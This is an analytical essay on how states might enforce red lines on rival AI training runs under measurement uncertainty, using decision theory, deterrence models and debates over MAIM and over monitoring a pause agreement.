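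Narrowing the band can also be expensive. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, the unexplained shortfall had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Much of the missing plutonium had probably stuck to the equipment, but the measurements were too uncertain to rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes in which staff handled the plutonium and measure what was inside. According to Lyman, the operator resisted until the dispute became public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and in November 1996 announced that the shortfall was below 10 kg.

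B could reveal less by letting a monitoring device add up the operations in each run and report only whether the total exceeded the limit, much like the AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. A would have to trust that B had not tampered with the device, and B would have to trust that the device sent A nothing else and contained no hidden way to disable the chips. Onlookers would also have less evidence for judging a disputed finding.

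B might therefore prefer a wide band with little inspection to a narrow one with a lot of inspection. To persuade B to accept more inspection, A would have to promise not to attack compliant sites, and B would have to believe that A would keep its promise even after learning exactly where the sites were.

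## Probabilistic red lines

With a confidence band, State A still decides whether to act based on a single measured value. It could instead build the uncertainty into the threat in two ways, either of which could be called a probabilistic red line. With a probability trigger, A promises to act once it believes the chance that B has crossed the line exceeds a stated level, such as 90%. With a graded threat, B's risk of attack rises with A's estimate, so a reading just over the limit carries a small risk and a reading far over it carries a large one.

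### How sure an enforcer should be

The right trigger depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that attacking B's data center would do A 10 units of harm through retaliation and lost trade, whether or not B crossed the limit. Suppose also that an unanswered crossing would do A 100 units of harm, all of which an attack would prevent.

If B complied, attacking leaves A 10 units worse off than holding back, so the cost of a false alarm, F, is 10. If B crossed, holding back costs 100 and attacking costs 10, so the cost of a miss, M, is 90. Let p be the probability that B crossed. Attacking is the better choice if

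p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

With these numbers the trigger is 10 / 100, or 10%.

If A attacks in 100 cases where the probability is exactly 10%, it hits 90 rivals that had not crossed the line. The rule allows this because A loses 900 units in total from the 90 mistaken attacks and saves 900 from the ten correct ones. Above the trigger, a larger share of attacks are correct. The rule also includes only A's losses, so harm to people in B counts only if A decides to include it. A should at least include in F any damage that false alarms do to B's reasons for restraint.

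An attack that might fail is worth less. If sabotage stops B's project only half the time, A loses 10 units by attacking a real violator, plus an expected 50 because the project may survive. M falls to 40, which raises the trigger to 20%.

Bayes' rule gives the measured value that corresponds to a trigger. The table uses the same assumptions as before, that B's run was at either 80% or 125% of the limit and that A's factor of uncertainty is 2.

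| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Trigger | A acts on estimates above, prior of 5% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 90% | 4.2 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Equal | 50% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.54 × 10^26 |
| 99 times | 1% | 0.63 × 10^26 | 0.28 × 10^26 |

With a 10% trigger, a suspicious government with a 50% prior would attack on an estimate of barely half the limit. That government would have an 87% chance of attacking over a compliant run at 80% of the limit. Whenever the trigger is lower than the prior, A attacks unless the measurement lowers the probability of a violation below the trigger, so B in effect has to prove that it complied.

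### Fear of a decisive lead and the one percent doctrine

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that states that feared for their survival might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage through AI, which is much like the strategic monopoly in the MAIM argument. That fear raises M in the decision rule. If A would lose 1,000 units from a crossing and still lose 10 from an attack, the trigger falls to 1%.

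Patell and Guest also note that a rival might not be certain that such an advantage is possible, that the leading country is on course to get it, or that the leader would use it to threaten others' survival. If A gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the expected loss from a crossing falls from 1,000 units to 125, and the trigger rises to 8%. An attack might itself start a nuclear war. If A puts the chance of that at 10% and the loss from such a war at 1,000 units, the expected loss from attacking rises to 110 units and the trigger to 88%.

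These inputs are invented, but they show how governments with the same fear can justify a trigger of 1% or 88%, depending on which doubts they take into account. Patell and Guest report that writers on the subject disagree widely about how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

The best-known low trigger is the "one percent doctrine". In November 2001, the CIA director briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. According to an account that the journalist Ron Suskind read out in an interview for PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney responded that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build or develop a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

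A 1% trigger can be reasonable, since a nuclear explosion in a city could easily do more than 99 times as much harm as questioning a few scientists who turn out to be innocent. But Cheney's version does not compare the harms. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and preventing it would do 50, prevention is worthwhile when the disaster is certain. At a 1% chance, prevention does 50 units of harm to avoid an expected 10.

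The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, which Jeremy Waldron reviewed in the London Review of Books. Waldron's example was Iraq, where acting against a possible threat led to tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths and a long occupation. Waldron also observed that few of the officials who sincerely thought Iraq might have banned weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%. Under the doctrine, their disagreements about the evidence would have made no difference.

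Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), discussing Suskind's book, noted that the Bush administration had obviously not treated every 1% threat as a certainty. Any enforcer with such a low threshold would find more cases than it could act on. It would have to choose among them on other grounds, which would expose it to accusations of arbitrary or pretextual enforcement.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

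The economist Thomas Schelling explained why a state might threaten only a risk of punishment. *Randomization of Promises and Threats* (Schelling, 1980) is a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. In its simplest model, B gains 1 unit by crossing the limit unpunished, loses X if A carries out its threat, and gets nothing if it complies. B does better to comply if the chance of punishment, r, satisfies

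r > 1 / (1 + X)

If X is 9, any chance above 10% is enough.

A has good reason not to threaten much more than that, because the threat may fail. Suppose A gains 1 unit if B complies and loses 10 if it has to attack. Suppose also that B has a 20% chance of crossing anyway, perhaps because it misunderstood the threat. Threatening certain attack is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2 units, so A would do better to make no threat. Threatening a 12% chance of attack still deters B whenever B can be deterred, and is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.12 × 10, or 0.56 units.

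In this model, a 12% chance of a penalty has the same effect as a guaranteed penalty 12% as large. A state that can impose sanctions of different sizes therefore doesn't need to randomize them. Chance is useful when the only available punishment can't be scaled down, as in Schelling's example of all-out nuclear war.

The next chapter describes what makes such a threat believable. A leader cannot raise the risk of war from 2% to 7% by announcing it. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe it. Rocking the boat, however, creates a real danger. The outcome then depends partly on things the threatener does not control, such as accidents, panic, misunderstandings or third parties. Schelling compared American forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, with the daily risk of detonation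 rising as an enemy passed from one wire to the next.

If the danger starts before the rival has complied, the rival must also be able to end it quickly, because a 1% weekly risk of disaster adds up to 41% over a year.

A red line on AI could work this way through escalation. Each step up the ladder of attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could make a wider war more likely, even if both governments wanted to avoid one. If A's leaders instead drew lots over whether to bomb a data center, they would still have full control over the decision, and B would have less reason to believe the threat.

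A graded threat does not make A's measurements more accurate. Suppose A never attacks when its estimate is below the limit, but attacks 10% of the time when the estimate is between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, 50% of the time between 1.5 and 2 times, and 90% of the time above that. The table compares this schedule with two rules without a lottery, again with k = 2.

| True size of B's run | Attack on any estimate over the limit | Graded schedule | Attack only above 1.54 × limit |
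|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the limit | 26% | 4% | 3% |
| 100% | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 125% | 74% | 23% | 28% |
| 200% | 97.5% | 61% | 77% |

In every column, B's risk rises with the size of its run, because measurement error makes the outcome uncertain for B even under a fixed rule. The graded schedule and the cut-off at 1.54 pose the same risk to B for a run exactly at the limit, but the cut-off catches more large violations. If A only wants to reduce false alarms, it should use a decision limit. The case for a lottery therefore depends on Schelling's argument about threats that are too large.

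### When a rising risk holds a rival back

B faces the same kind of gamble as a company subject to unclear rules, and lawyers and economists have studied how such companies respond. The standard analysis is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), sets out the mathematics.

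The model concerns a firm that profits from an activity that harms others, such as running trains that throw sparks onto fields. Let L be the harm and q the chance that a court finds the firm liable and makes it pay for all of that harm. Both rise with the level of activity, and L′ and q′ are the rates at which they rise. At the level that is best for society, the firm has an incentive to go further if

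(1 − q) × L′ > q′ × L

and to hold back more than it should if the inequality is reversed. The left side is the part of any extra harm that the firm expects to escape paying for. The right side is the extra risk of having to pay the whole bill.

Whether the firm runs too many or too few trains depends on how fast the chance of liability rises, as well as how high it is. Suppose the harm is 100, one more train adds 10 to it, and the chance of liability is 50%. The left side is then 5. If one more train raises the chance of liability by 8 percentage points, the right side is 8 and the firm runs too few trains. If it raises the chance by only 2 points, the right side is 2 and the firm runs too many.

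Calfee and Craswell show that errors don't necessarily cancel out even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Risk aversion makes firms more cautious. The same incentives arise if the rule is clear but the court measures the firm's conduct with error, which is State A's situation.

Unlike in this model, the penalty for crossing a red line hardly depends on the size of the violation. B loses its data center whether it exceeded the limit by 1% or by 100%. The next table assumes that each doubling of a run is worth 1 unit to B and that A attacks whenever its estimate is over the limit, with k = 2.

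| Size of B's run | Gain over a run at half the limit | Chance of attack | Net gain if an attack costs B 10 | If an attack costs B 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the limit | 0 | 2.5% | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | −4.0 | 0.25 |
| 200% | 2 | 97.5% | −7.75 | 0.54 |
| 400% | 3 | nearly 100% | −7.0 | 1.5 |

If an attack would do B great harm, B stays far below the limit and gives up training that the rule allows. If the harm would be small compared with what B hopes to gain, B ignores the limit. It then has no reason to stop at a small violation, because going from two to four times the limit raises its risk of attack by only about 2.5 percentage points.

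The graded schedule would change B's choice in cases between these extremes. If B would lose 5 units in an attack, the fixed rule holds B to a little over half the limit, while the graded schedule makes B's best choice about 90% of it. The cut-off at 1.54 times the limit has nearly the same effect, so A could avoid excessive caution without a lottery.

All of this assumes that B knows the odds, but in practice B would have to guess A's factor of uncertainty, the assumptions behind A's estimates and A's willingness to fight. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) summarizes later research which found that uncertainty about the law or the facts harms firms when larger violations are more likely to bring enforcement. If that also holds for states, B has its own reason to help A measure more accurately, though it must weigh this against the danger of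 showing A where to strike.

### Objections to probabilistic red lines

Nobody outside A's government can check a stated probability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which examines threats of sabotage as a way of restraining AI projects, says that deterrence needs clear red lines that can be monitored and are clearly communicated. A probability trigger fails that test, as does the unquantified trigger in the MAIM argument, because B cannot observe A's beliefs. A could solve this by publishing the estimate that corresponds to its trigger, but the trigger would then be an ordinary decision limit.

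Outsiders could in principle test a long series of A's judgments, since events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. But an enforcer would make few such judgments about AI, and the true size of a secret training run might never become known.

Analysts also start from different priors. In the earlier example, A's estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 led one observer to a 7% probability that the line had been crossed and the other to 58%. With a 10% trigger, the first would hold back and the second would attack. Averaging their answers gives about 33%, well over the trigger, so whoever selects the analysts can largely determine whether an attack follows.

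A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it. Two reports might both give a probability of 10%, one based on months of inspections and the other on a rumor. The decision rule would treat them alike if A had to decide at once, but A would have more reason to investigate the rumor if it could wait. In the original example, where F is 10 and M is 90, either choice at the trigger has an expected cost of 9 units. An inspection that settled the question in time would be worth up to 9 units to A, almost the cost of a false alarm.

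Leaders may also refuse to follow the result of a random draw. They will be tempted to ignore a result that requires an attack over a reading most of their advisers doubt, and they may attack a rival they are sure has cheated even if the result is to spare it. Outsiders who cannot see the draw cannot tell whether the leaders obeyed it. Even an honest lottery can treat two identical violators differently, which looks arbitrary to the one that loses its data center. A could reply that both faced the same odds, but only if it had published the odds and let others witness the draw.

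Handing the launch decision to a machine would make it harder for leaders to back out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether this makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to intervene. In all three groups, they found some evidence, though not consistent, that threats backed by an automated launch system were more credible or effective than explicit threats that left humans in control. Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought automation was more likely to cause an accidental launch.

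An automated red line on AI would also act on an estimate of training compute that could be wrong by a factor of three, whereas nuclear explosions on a country's own territory are hard to mistake. The system would respond to false alarms as reliably as to real violations.

### How officials respond to numerical probabilities

A probability trigger requires analysts to give leaders a number. American intelligence agencies have usually preferred words such as "likely", partly because they fear that numbers make guesses look scientific and encourage rash decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested that fear on 407 students in two American military education programs, most of them senior officers, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

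In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or aid program for local security forces. Some read the probabilities in words and others in numbers. In one version of the rescue, it was "likely" (or 65% likely) that the hostages were at the suspected site and, if they were, "very likely" (or 80% likely) that soldiers could bring them out alive. Participants rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

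| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when chances were in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 at the National War College | All | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| The same group | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.92 |
| 199 at Air University | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online | All | −0.45 |

Numbers did not make people more eager to act. The Air University group also became more willing to wait, with average support for delay rising from 3.14 to 4.11. But the evidence for greater caution among officials comes mainly from one story, and the study did not establish the cause. People may multiply probabilities when they are given as numbers. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of saving them if they are, the chance of success is only 52%, which "likely" and "very likely" do not convey.

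The second experiment asked people to estimate probabilities themselves, on questions such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Those who answered in numbers chose more extreme values and were less accurate than those who used words. Among officials, their average error score was 14% worse. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap, and the better half of participants showed no significant difference. Friedman and colleagues suspect that trained analysts would do better.

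The later survey of almost 1,900 officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found similar overconfidence whether people used words or numbers. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, while those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. These were quick answers to survey questions, and a real intelligence assessment would involve much more work. But if A's judgments were no better, 43 of every 100 attacks it made at a stated probability of 90% would hit a rival that had complied, instead of the ten it expected. At a stated 10%, A would underestimate the chance of a crossing, and 68 of every 100 attacks would hit a compliant rival instead of 90. Its trigger would then be higher than it intended, and it would miss crossings that its own rule told it to act on. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence,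 so A could correct some of this before it relied on any stated probability.

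## False alarms and preventive action against an innocent rival

When an enforcer sometimes attacks a rival that has complied, other rivals learn that compliance does not make them safe, and the enforcer must consider why any of them would still comply. Game theory is one way to trace these reactions step by step. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) presents a model in which two rational governments can go to war over a weapons program that does not exist.

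### A rival that may be arming in secret

The simplest version of the game has two periods. The rival first decides whether to pay for a military program that will make it stronger in the second period. The enforcer cannot see this decision, but if the rival is arming, there is a probability d that the enforcer receives a signal revealing the program. If the rival is not arming, there is never a signal. The enforcer then either makes a peaceful offer or starts a preventive war that stops any program.

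Debs and Monteiro's online appendix (2013) works out what each side will do. The answer depends on three more quantities. G is the amount that a finished program would shift from the enforcer to the rival, c is what the program costs the rival, and W is the cost of a preventive war. If G is smaller than c, the rival has no reason to arm. If G is smaller than W, the enforcer would rather live with the program than fight. The danger arises when G is larger than both. Peace then requires

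(1 − d) × G ≤ c

The left side is the expected value of a secret program to the rival, since the enforcer will attack any program it discovers. If that value is no more than the program costs, the rival does not arm, and the enforcer has no reason to attack. Under full transparency, d is 100% and the left side is zero, so the threat of war deters the rival from arming however large the shift in power would be.

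Suppose G is 20, c is 4 and W is 5. Peace then requires the enforcer to detect at least 80% of programs. If it detects only 60%, a secret program is worth 8 to the rival and costs 4. The rival would always arm if the enforcer took silence as a sign of innocence. But an enforcer that expected this would always attack, and then arming would be a waste of money. Neither side can settle on a fixed course, so each acts unpredictably, just often enough to keep the other undecided:

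chance that the rival arms = W / [d × W + (1 − d) × G]

chance of peace when there is no signal = c / [(1 − d) × G]

With these numbers, about 45 of every 100 rivals arm, and the enforcer detects and attacks 27 of them. The other 73 rivals give no signal, although 18 of them are arming. The enforcer attacks half of those 73, including about 9 of the 18 that are arming and 27 of the 55 that have no program, so 43% of all its attacks hit an unarmed rival.

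| Chance of detecting a program | Rival arms | Enforcer attacks without a signal | Enforcer attacks at all | Share of attacks that hit unarmed rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 75% | 76% | 69% |
| 40% | 36% | 67% | 71% | 60% |
| 60% | 45% | 50% | 64% | 43% |
| 70% | 53% | 33% | 58% | 27% |
| 80% or more | never | never | never | none |

When detection is poor, finding no sign that a rival is arming is weak evidence of its innocence, so the enforcer attacks more often without such a sign. Rivals arm less often as a result, and more of the attacks are mistaken.

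In a longer version, the game repeats, and an attack stops the rival from arming for a set number of periods. The next table uses the same numbers, with 60% detection and each period given 90% of the weight of the one before.

| Periods an attack prevents arming | Rival arms | Enforcer attacks at all | Share of attacks that hit unarmed rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | never | none |
| 2 | 75% | 72% | 17% |
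| 5 | 22% | 57% | 69% |
| 10 | 13% | 54% | 81% |

An attack that prevents arming for only one period is not worth making, so the rival arms freely. A more effective attack is worth making on weaker suspicion, and that threat deters most rivals from arming. But the enforcer still attacks half of the silent rivals, because that share depends only on what a program costs the rival and what the rival gains from it. Since fewer of the silent rivals are armed, more of the attacks hit states that have no program.

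These mistaken attacks happen when the enforcer has seen no signal. Debs and Monteiro left out the false alarms that measurement error produces, and adding them removes the peaceful outcome. Suppose the enforcer in the two-period game detects 90% of weapons programs, but 5% of unarmed rivals also set off a signal. If no rival ever armed, every signal would be false and a rational enforcer would ignore it, so rivals could arm safely. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy, about 2% of rivals arm and the enforcer attacks after 89% of signals. Three quarters of its attacks hit unarmed rivals. An enforcer could avoid this outcome only by committing to act on signals it believed were false.

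### Iraq and David Lake's objection

The model's main example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that the United States expected a war with limited losses, feared that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would end its freedom to act against Saddam Hussein, and could not be sure of detecting a program in time. The attacks of September 11, 2001, increased that fear and reduced the government's trust in its own intelligence. North Korea did have a nuclear program, but even before it had a bomb, it could do great damage to American allies with conventional weapons, and the United States had few options against it. By this account, Washington attacked Iraq, which had no nuclear program, rather than North Korea because it expected smaller losses from a war in Iraq.

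David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He agreed with much of the argument but doubted that uncertainty had caused the war, since nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. He also thought the model left out the reason Saddam did not prove his innocence when war was almost certain. Lake believed Saddam wanted Iran and Iraq's Shiite majority to keep wondering whether he had such weapons. He also argued that the administration had failed to count the cost of governing Iraq after the invasion.

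Debs and Monteiro answered that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade before the war, so that could not explain why the war came in 2003. This is a good answer about timing, but it does not address Lake's point about certainty. In their model, the enforcer attacks silent rivals because it cannot tell which ones are arming, and more accurate monitoring would prevent the war. But an administration that had already made up its mind would have treated a clean inspection as evidence that Iraq was hiding its weapons better.

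Lake's point about cost also matters for any enforcer. An enforcer that estimates W at 5 when it is really 25 may attack even though living with a finished program would have cost it only 20.

### Why false alarms weaken deterrence

In Debs and Monteiro's model, an innocent rival loses nothing when the enforcer attacks, because the peaceful offer was worth no more to it than war. A state that loses a working data center does lose something, so false alarms also reduce its incentive to obey the rule. The legal economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell described this effect in a 1989 article on legal error and the incentive to obey the law. Someone who is thinking of breaking a rule compares the punishment they can expect if they break it with the punishment they can expect if they obey. Convicting the innocent reduces the incentive to obey by making obedience more dangerous, just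 as acquitting the guilty does by making it safer to break the rule.

Suppose an attack costs State B an amount X. Let P₁ be the chance of an attack if B crosses the limit and P₀ the chance if B complies. B does better to comply if

(P₁ − P₀) × X > gain from crossing

If State B's loss from an attack, X, is 10 and State A attacks 80% of violators and 5% of compliant states, the difference is 75 percentage points, and the threat deters B from crossing for any gain below 7.5. If A attacks 80% of violators and 40% of compliant states, the difference is 40 points, and B will cross for any gain above 4. Violators face the same danger in both cases, but restraint protects B much less in the second.

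A could restore the lost deterrence by making its attacks almost twice as destructive, but innocent states would also suffer more. A could also be more careful about whom it attacks, since attacking only 45% of violators and 5% of compliant states deters exactly as well as attacking 80% and 40%. If an attack also destroys whatever B gained by crossing, the largest gain that A can deter rises to 37.5 when A attacks 80% of violators and 5% of compliant states, and to 20 when it attacks 80% and 40%. The ratio between the two stays the same.

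Measurement error narrows the difference between B's expected loss from exceeding the limit and from staying under it, because A will miss some violations and attack after some compliant runs. The next table compares a run at 125% of the limit with one at 80%, assuming that A attacks whenever its estimate is above the limit and that B loses 10 if attacked.

| Factor of uncertainty | Attack if B crosses | Attack if B complies | Largest gain that A can deter |
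|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 95% | 5% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 74% | 26% | 4.7 |
| 3.4 | 64% | 36% | 2.8 |

A higher decision limit protects innocent rivals, but past some point it weakens deterrence, so A has to decide how much deterrence to give up. Suppose B is choosing between a run at 80% of the limit and one at twice the limit, and A's factor of uncertainty is 2. If A acts on any estimate over the limit, it is 71 percentage points more likely to act against the larger run than the smaller one. Raising the decision limit to 1.26 times the limit increases this difference to 80 points, the most that A can achieve. The 5% false-alarm standard puts the decision limit at 1.79 times the limit, which reduces the difference to 61 points.

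Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker when B can lower its risk of a false alarm by staying farther below the limit. False alarms may then make B more cautious, just as uncertain legal standards make companies more cautious. If the false alarms come from a forged document or a wrong assumption about B's chips, extra restraint may not prevent them, so B has less reason to hold back.

False alarms can also lead an innocent state to attack. If B would lose 10 by being attacked and 4 by attacking first, it prefers to attack first if it thinks the chance of a false alarm is above 40%. If A knows this, it has a reason to strike before B does, even if neither has crossed any limit.

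### Whether rivals can observe each other's AI projects

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that MAIM, the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, is prone to both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage its projects, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might overlook a powerful new model architecture, and China would reach superintelligence first.

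Arnold thinks the usual indicators (chips, computing power and data centers) reveal too little about new algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to track, and in many laboratories at once. Spying is also dangerous, because access that lets a state monitor a rival's project also lets it steal from the project.

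Arnold would have states track algorithms, architectures, data, talent and energy as well. That should reduce misses, but it could increase false alarms. If A watches ten independent indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and attacks when any one of them looks alarming, it has a 40% chance of attacking a compliant rival. To avoid this, A would have to combine the indicators into one judgment, but nobody has enough experience with superintelligence projects to know how much weight to give each one.

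The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a red line the enforcer can monitor, and that MAIM has none. Hendrycks had suggested a line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. A rival could approach that point in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. A model that improves at programming usually improves at AI research too, and developers can extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. Anthropic had difficulty telling whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research, which supports MIRI on this point.

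*Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the enforcer needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI proposes earlier red lines, such as on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to see, so the enforcer would make fewer measurement errors. But many more harmless projects would cross such a line, and MIRI accepts that some benefits of AI would come later.

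Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that governments would spy on each other's projects and consider sabotage even without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would make this more orderly through a known ladder of escalation, continuing talks and eventually verification. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

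Hendrycks and Khoja are right that there would be false alarms without MAIM too. The comparison with the power grid is weaker, because everyone would notice a national blackout and only the United States' response would be uncertain. With a secret AI project, the enforcer may not know whether anything has happened.

Their ladder of escalation gives an innocent rival some protection, because a false alarm on a low rung does less damage and leaves the rival time to respond. They add that a rival which ignores early sabotage, refuses to negotiate and hardens its projects will have confirmed its hostile intentions. But an innocent state might also harden its data centers after someone sabotaged them. Suppose 90% of guilty rivals and 60% of innocent ones would do so. An enforcer that initially thought there was a 20% chance the rival was guilty should raise that estimate to only 27% after seeing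 it harden its data centers.

The two sides also disagree about how well sabotage works. In Debs and Monteiro's repeated game, its effectiveness determines who bears the risk. MIRI expects sabotage to slow AI projects without stopping them, and notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. If MIRI is right, a rational enforcer may not attack, and the rival will continue its project. If sabotage works as well as Hendrycks and Khoja think, the threat will deter more rivals, but a larger share of attacks will be mistakes.

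### Monitoring an agreement to pause

An agreement between two AI powers could make attacks unnecessary, but it would still need monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause in frontier AI development. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that one country leads by six months and that each country may secretly resume work during the pause. Monitors produce findings against a cheating country at random times, averaging m a month. If a finding arrives before the cheating country has caught up or pulled decisively ahead, the other country resumes development too, and the pause becomes a race.

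The example gives each country 2.5 units if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and succeeds, and 1.0 if both race. The response window, w, is the number of months in which a finding still arrives in time. The chance that no finding arrives is e^(−mw), so a country prefers to comply if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

With a 12-month window, m need only be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. A country that cheats then still has a 68% chance of success. Deterrence works because success leaves the country only 0.7 units better off than complying, while a timely finding leaves it 1.5 units worse off.

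This result depends heavily on the payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 units for every unit of m, so neither will accept more than about 0.056 findings a month. If a successful breakout were worth 4 units instead of 3.2, deterrence would require 0.058 findings a month, and the agreement would fail at the start. Deterrence is also a weak standard for a government that regards a breakout as a catastrophe. Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the countries would accept.

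The model assumes that every finding is true. Gan says that false findings would need a richer model and could make agreement harder. As a rough extension, suppose there is a 20% chance of a false finding during the window, whether or not anyone cheats, and that a false finding also sets off a race. The value of complying is then 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.2 units, down from 2.5. The amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating does not change, because a false finding is as likely to spoil a secret breakout as an honest pause. But each country gains less from the agreement, so it will pay less to monitor it.

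That loss matters more as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch the leader if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. Shorter catch-up times require more monitoring, and in Gan's example the cost of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement after 18.9 months. With the 20% chance of a false finding, this happens after about 12 months.

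### Putting the response to a vote

An enforcer could guard against its own mistakes by acting only with allies. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), Torgeir Aambø of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studies a coalition of four states that vote on whether to retaliate. Aambø treats the coalition as a test that distinguishes real attacks from false alarms. Each member votes according to its own information, and the coalition retaliates if enough members vote yes. The paper is about nuclear deterrence, but the same arithmetic applies to a red line on AI.

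The table applies the method to two of Aambø's cases. In one, each member votes to respond to 85% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. In the other, the figures are 60% and 20%.

| Yes votes needed | Real attacks answered, good information | False responses, good information | Real attacks answered, poor information | False responses, poor information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | over 99.9% | 19% | 97% | 59% |
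| 2 of 4 | 99% | 1.4% | 82% | 18% |
| 3 of 4 | 89% | under 0.1% | 48% | 3% |
| 4 of 4 | 52% | under 0.1% | 13% | 0.2% |

Aambø compares rules by the rate of true responses minus the rate of false ones, the same difference on which Polinsky and Shavell's argument depends. Requiring two votes of four usually gives the best result. Across 13 invented combinations of good and bad information, that rule produced responses to about 92% of real attacks and false responses 12% of the time. Letting one member decide alone did worst. Aambø calls two votes of four the majority rule, although a strict majority would be three.

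Aambø also calculates that an adversary facing a 92% chance of retaliation would attack only if the benefit were about 11.5 times the loss from retaliation. This assumes that a state is safe if it holds back. If it still faces a 12% chance of a false response, a benefit of 10 times the loss is enough.

The bigger problem is the model's assumption that members' errors are independent, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely. If four allied governments all rely on State A's estimate of B's training run, they will probably vote the same way, whether or not the estimate is right. Voting would then add legitimacy but little accuracy. A coalition would benefit more if each member estimated the run from its own sources before seeing the others' figures.

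### Waiting for better evidence

An enforcer that doubts its evidence can usually wait for more, but the chance to act may pass. The earlier example put the cost of a false alarm at 10 units and the cost of a miss at 90. Suppose A could order an inquiry that would settle whether B had crossed the limit. Let p be A's current probability of a crossing and h the chance that B's project gets beyond A's reach before the inquiry ends. Attacking now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 10, and waiting has an expected cost of p × h × 90. Waiting is better if

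h < (1 − p) × 10 / (p × 90)

| A's probability that B crossed | Waiting is better if the chance of losing the opportunity is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 3% |

At 30%, A should accept up to a one-in-four risk of losing its chance. At 80%, it should wait only if the risk is very small. A real inquiry would seldom settle the question completely, so the acceptable risks are somewhat lower in practice.

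It therefore matters how much of the available time an inquiry takes. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks with the company's help. A review of that length would take about a fifth of Gan's 12-month window at the start of a pause, and 44% of the window two years into the pause. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, Gan puts the initial window at 4.4 months, and the same review would take more than half of it.

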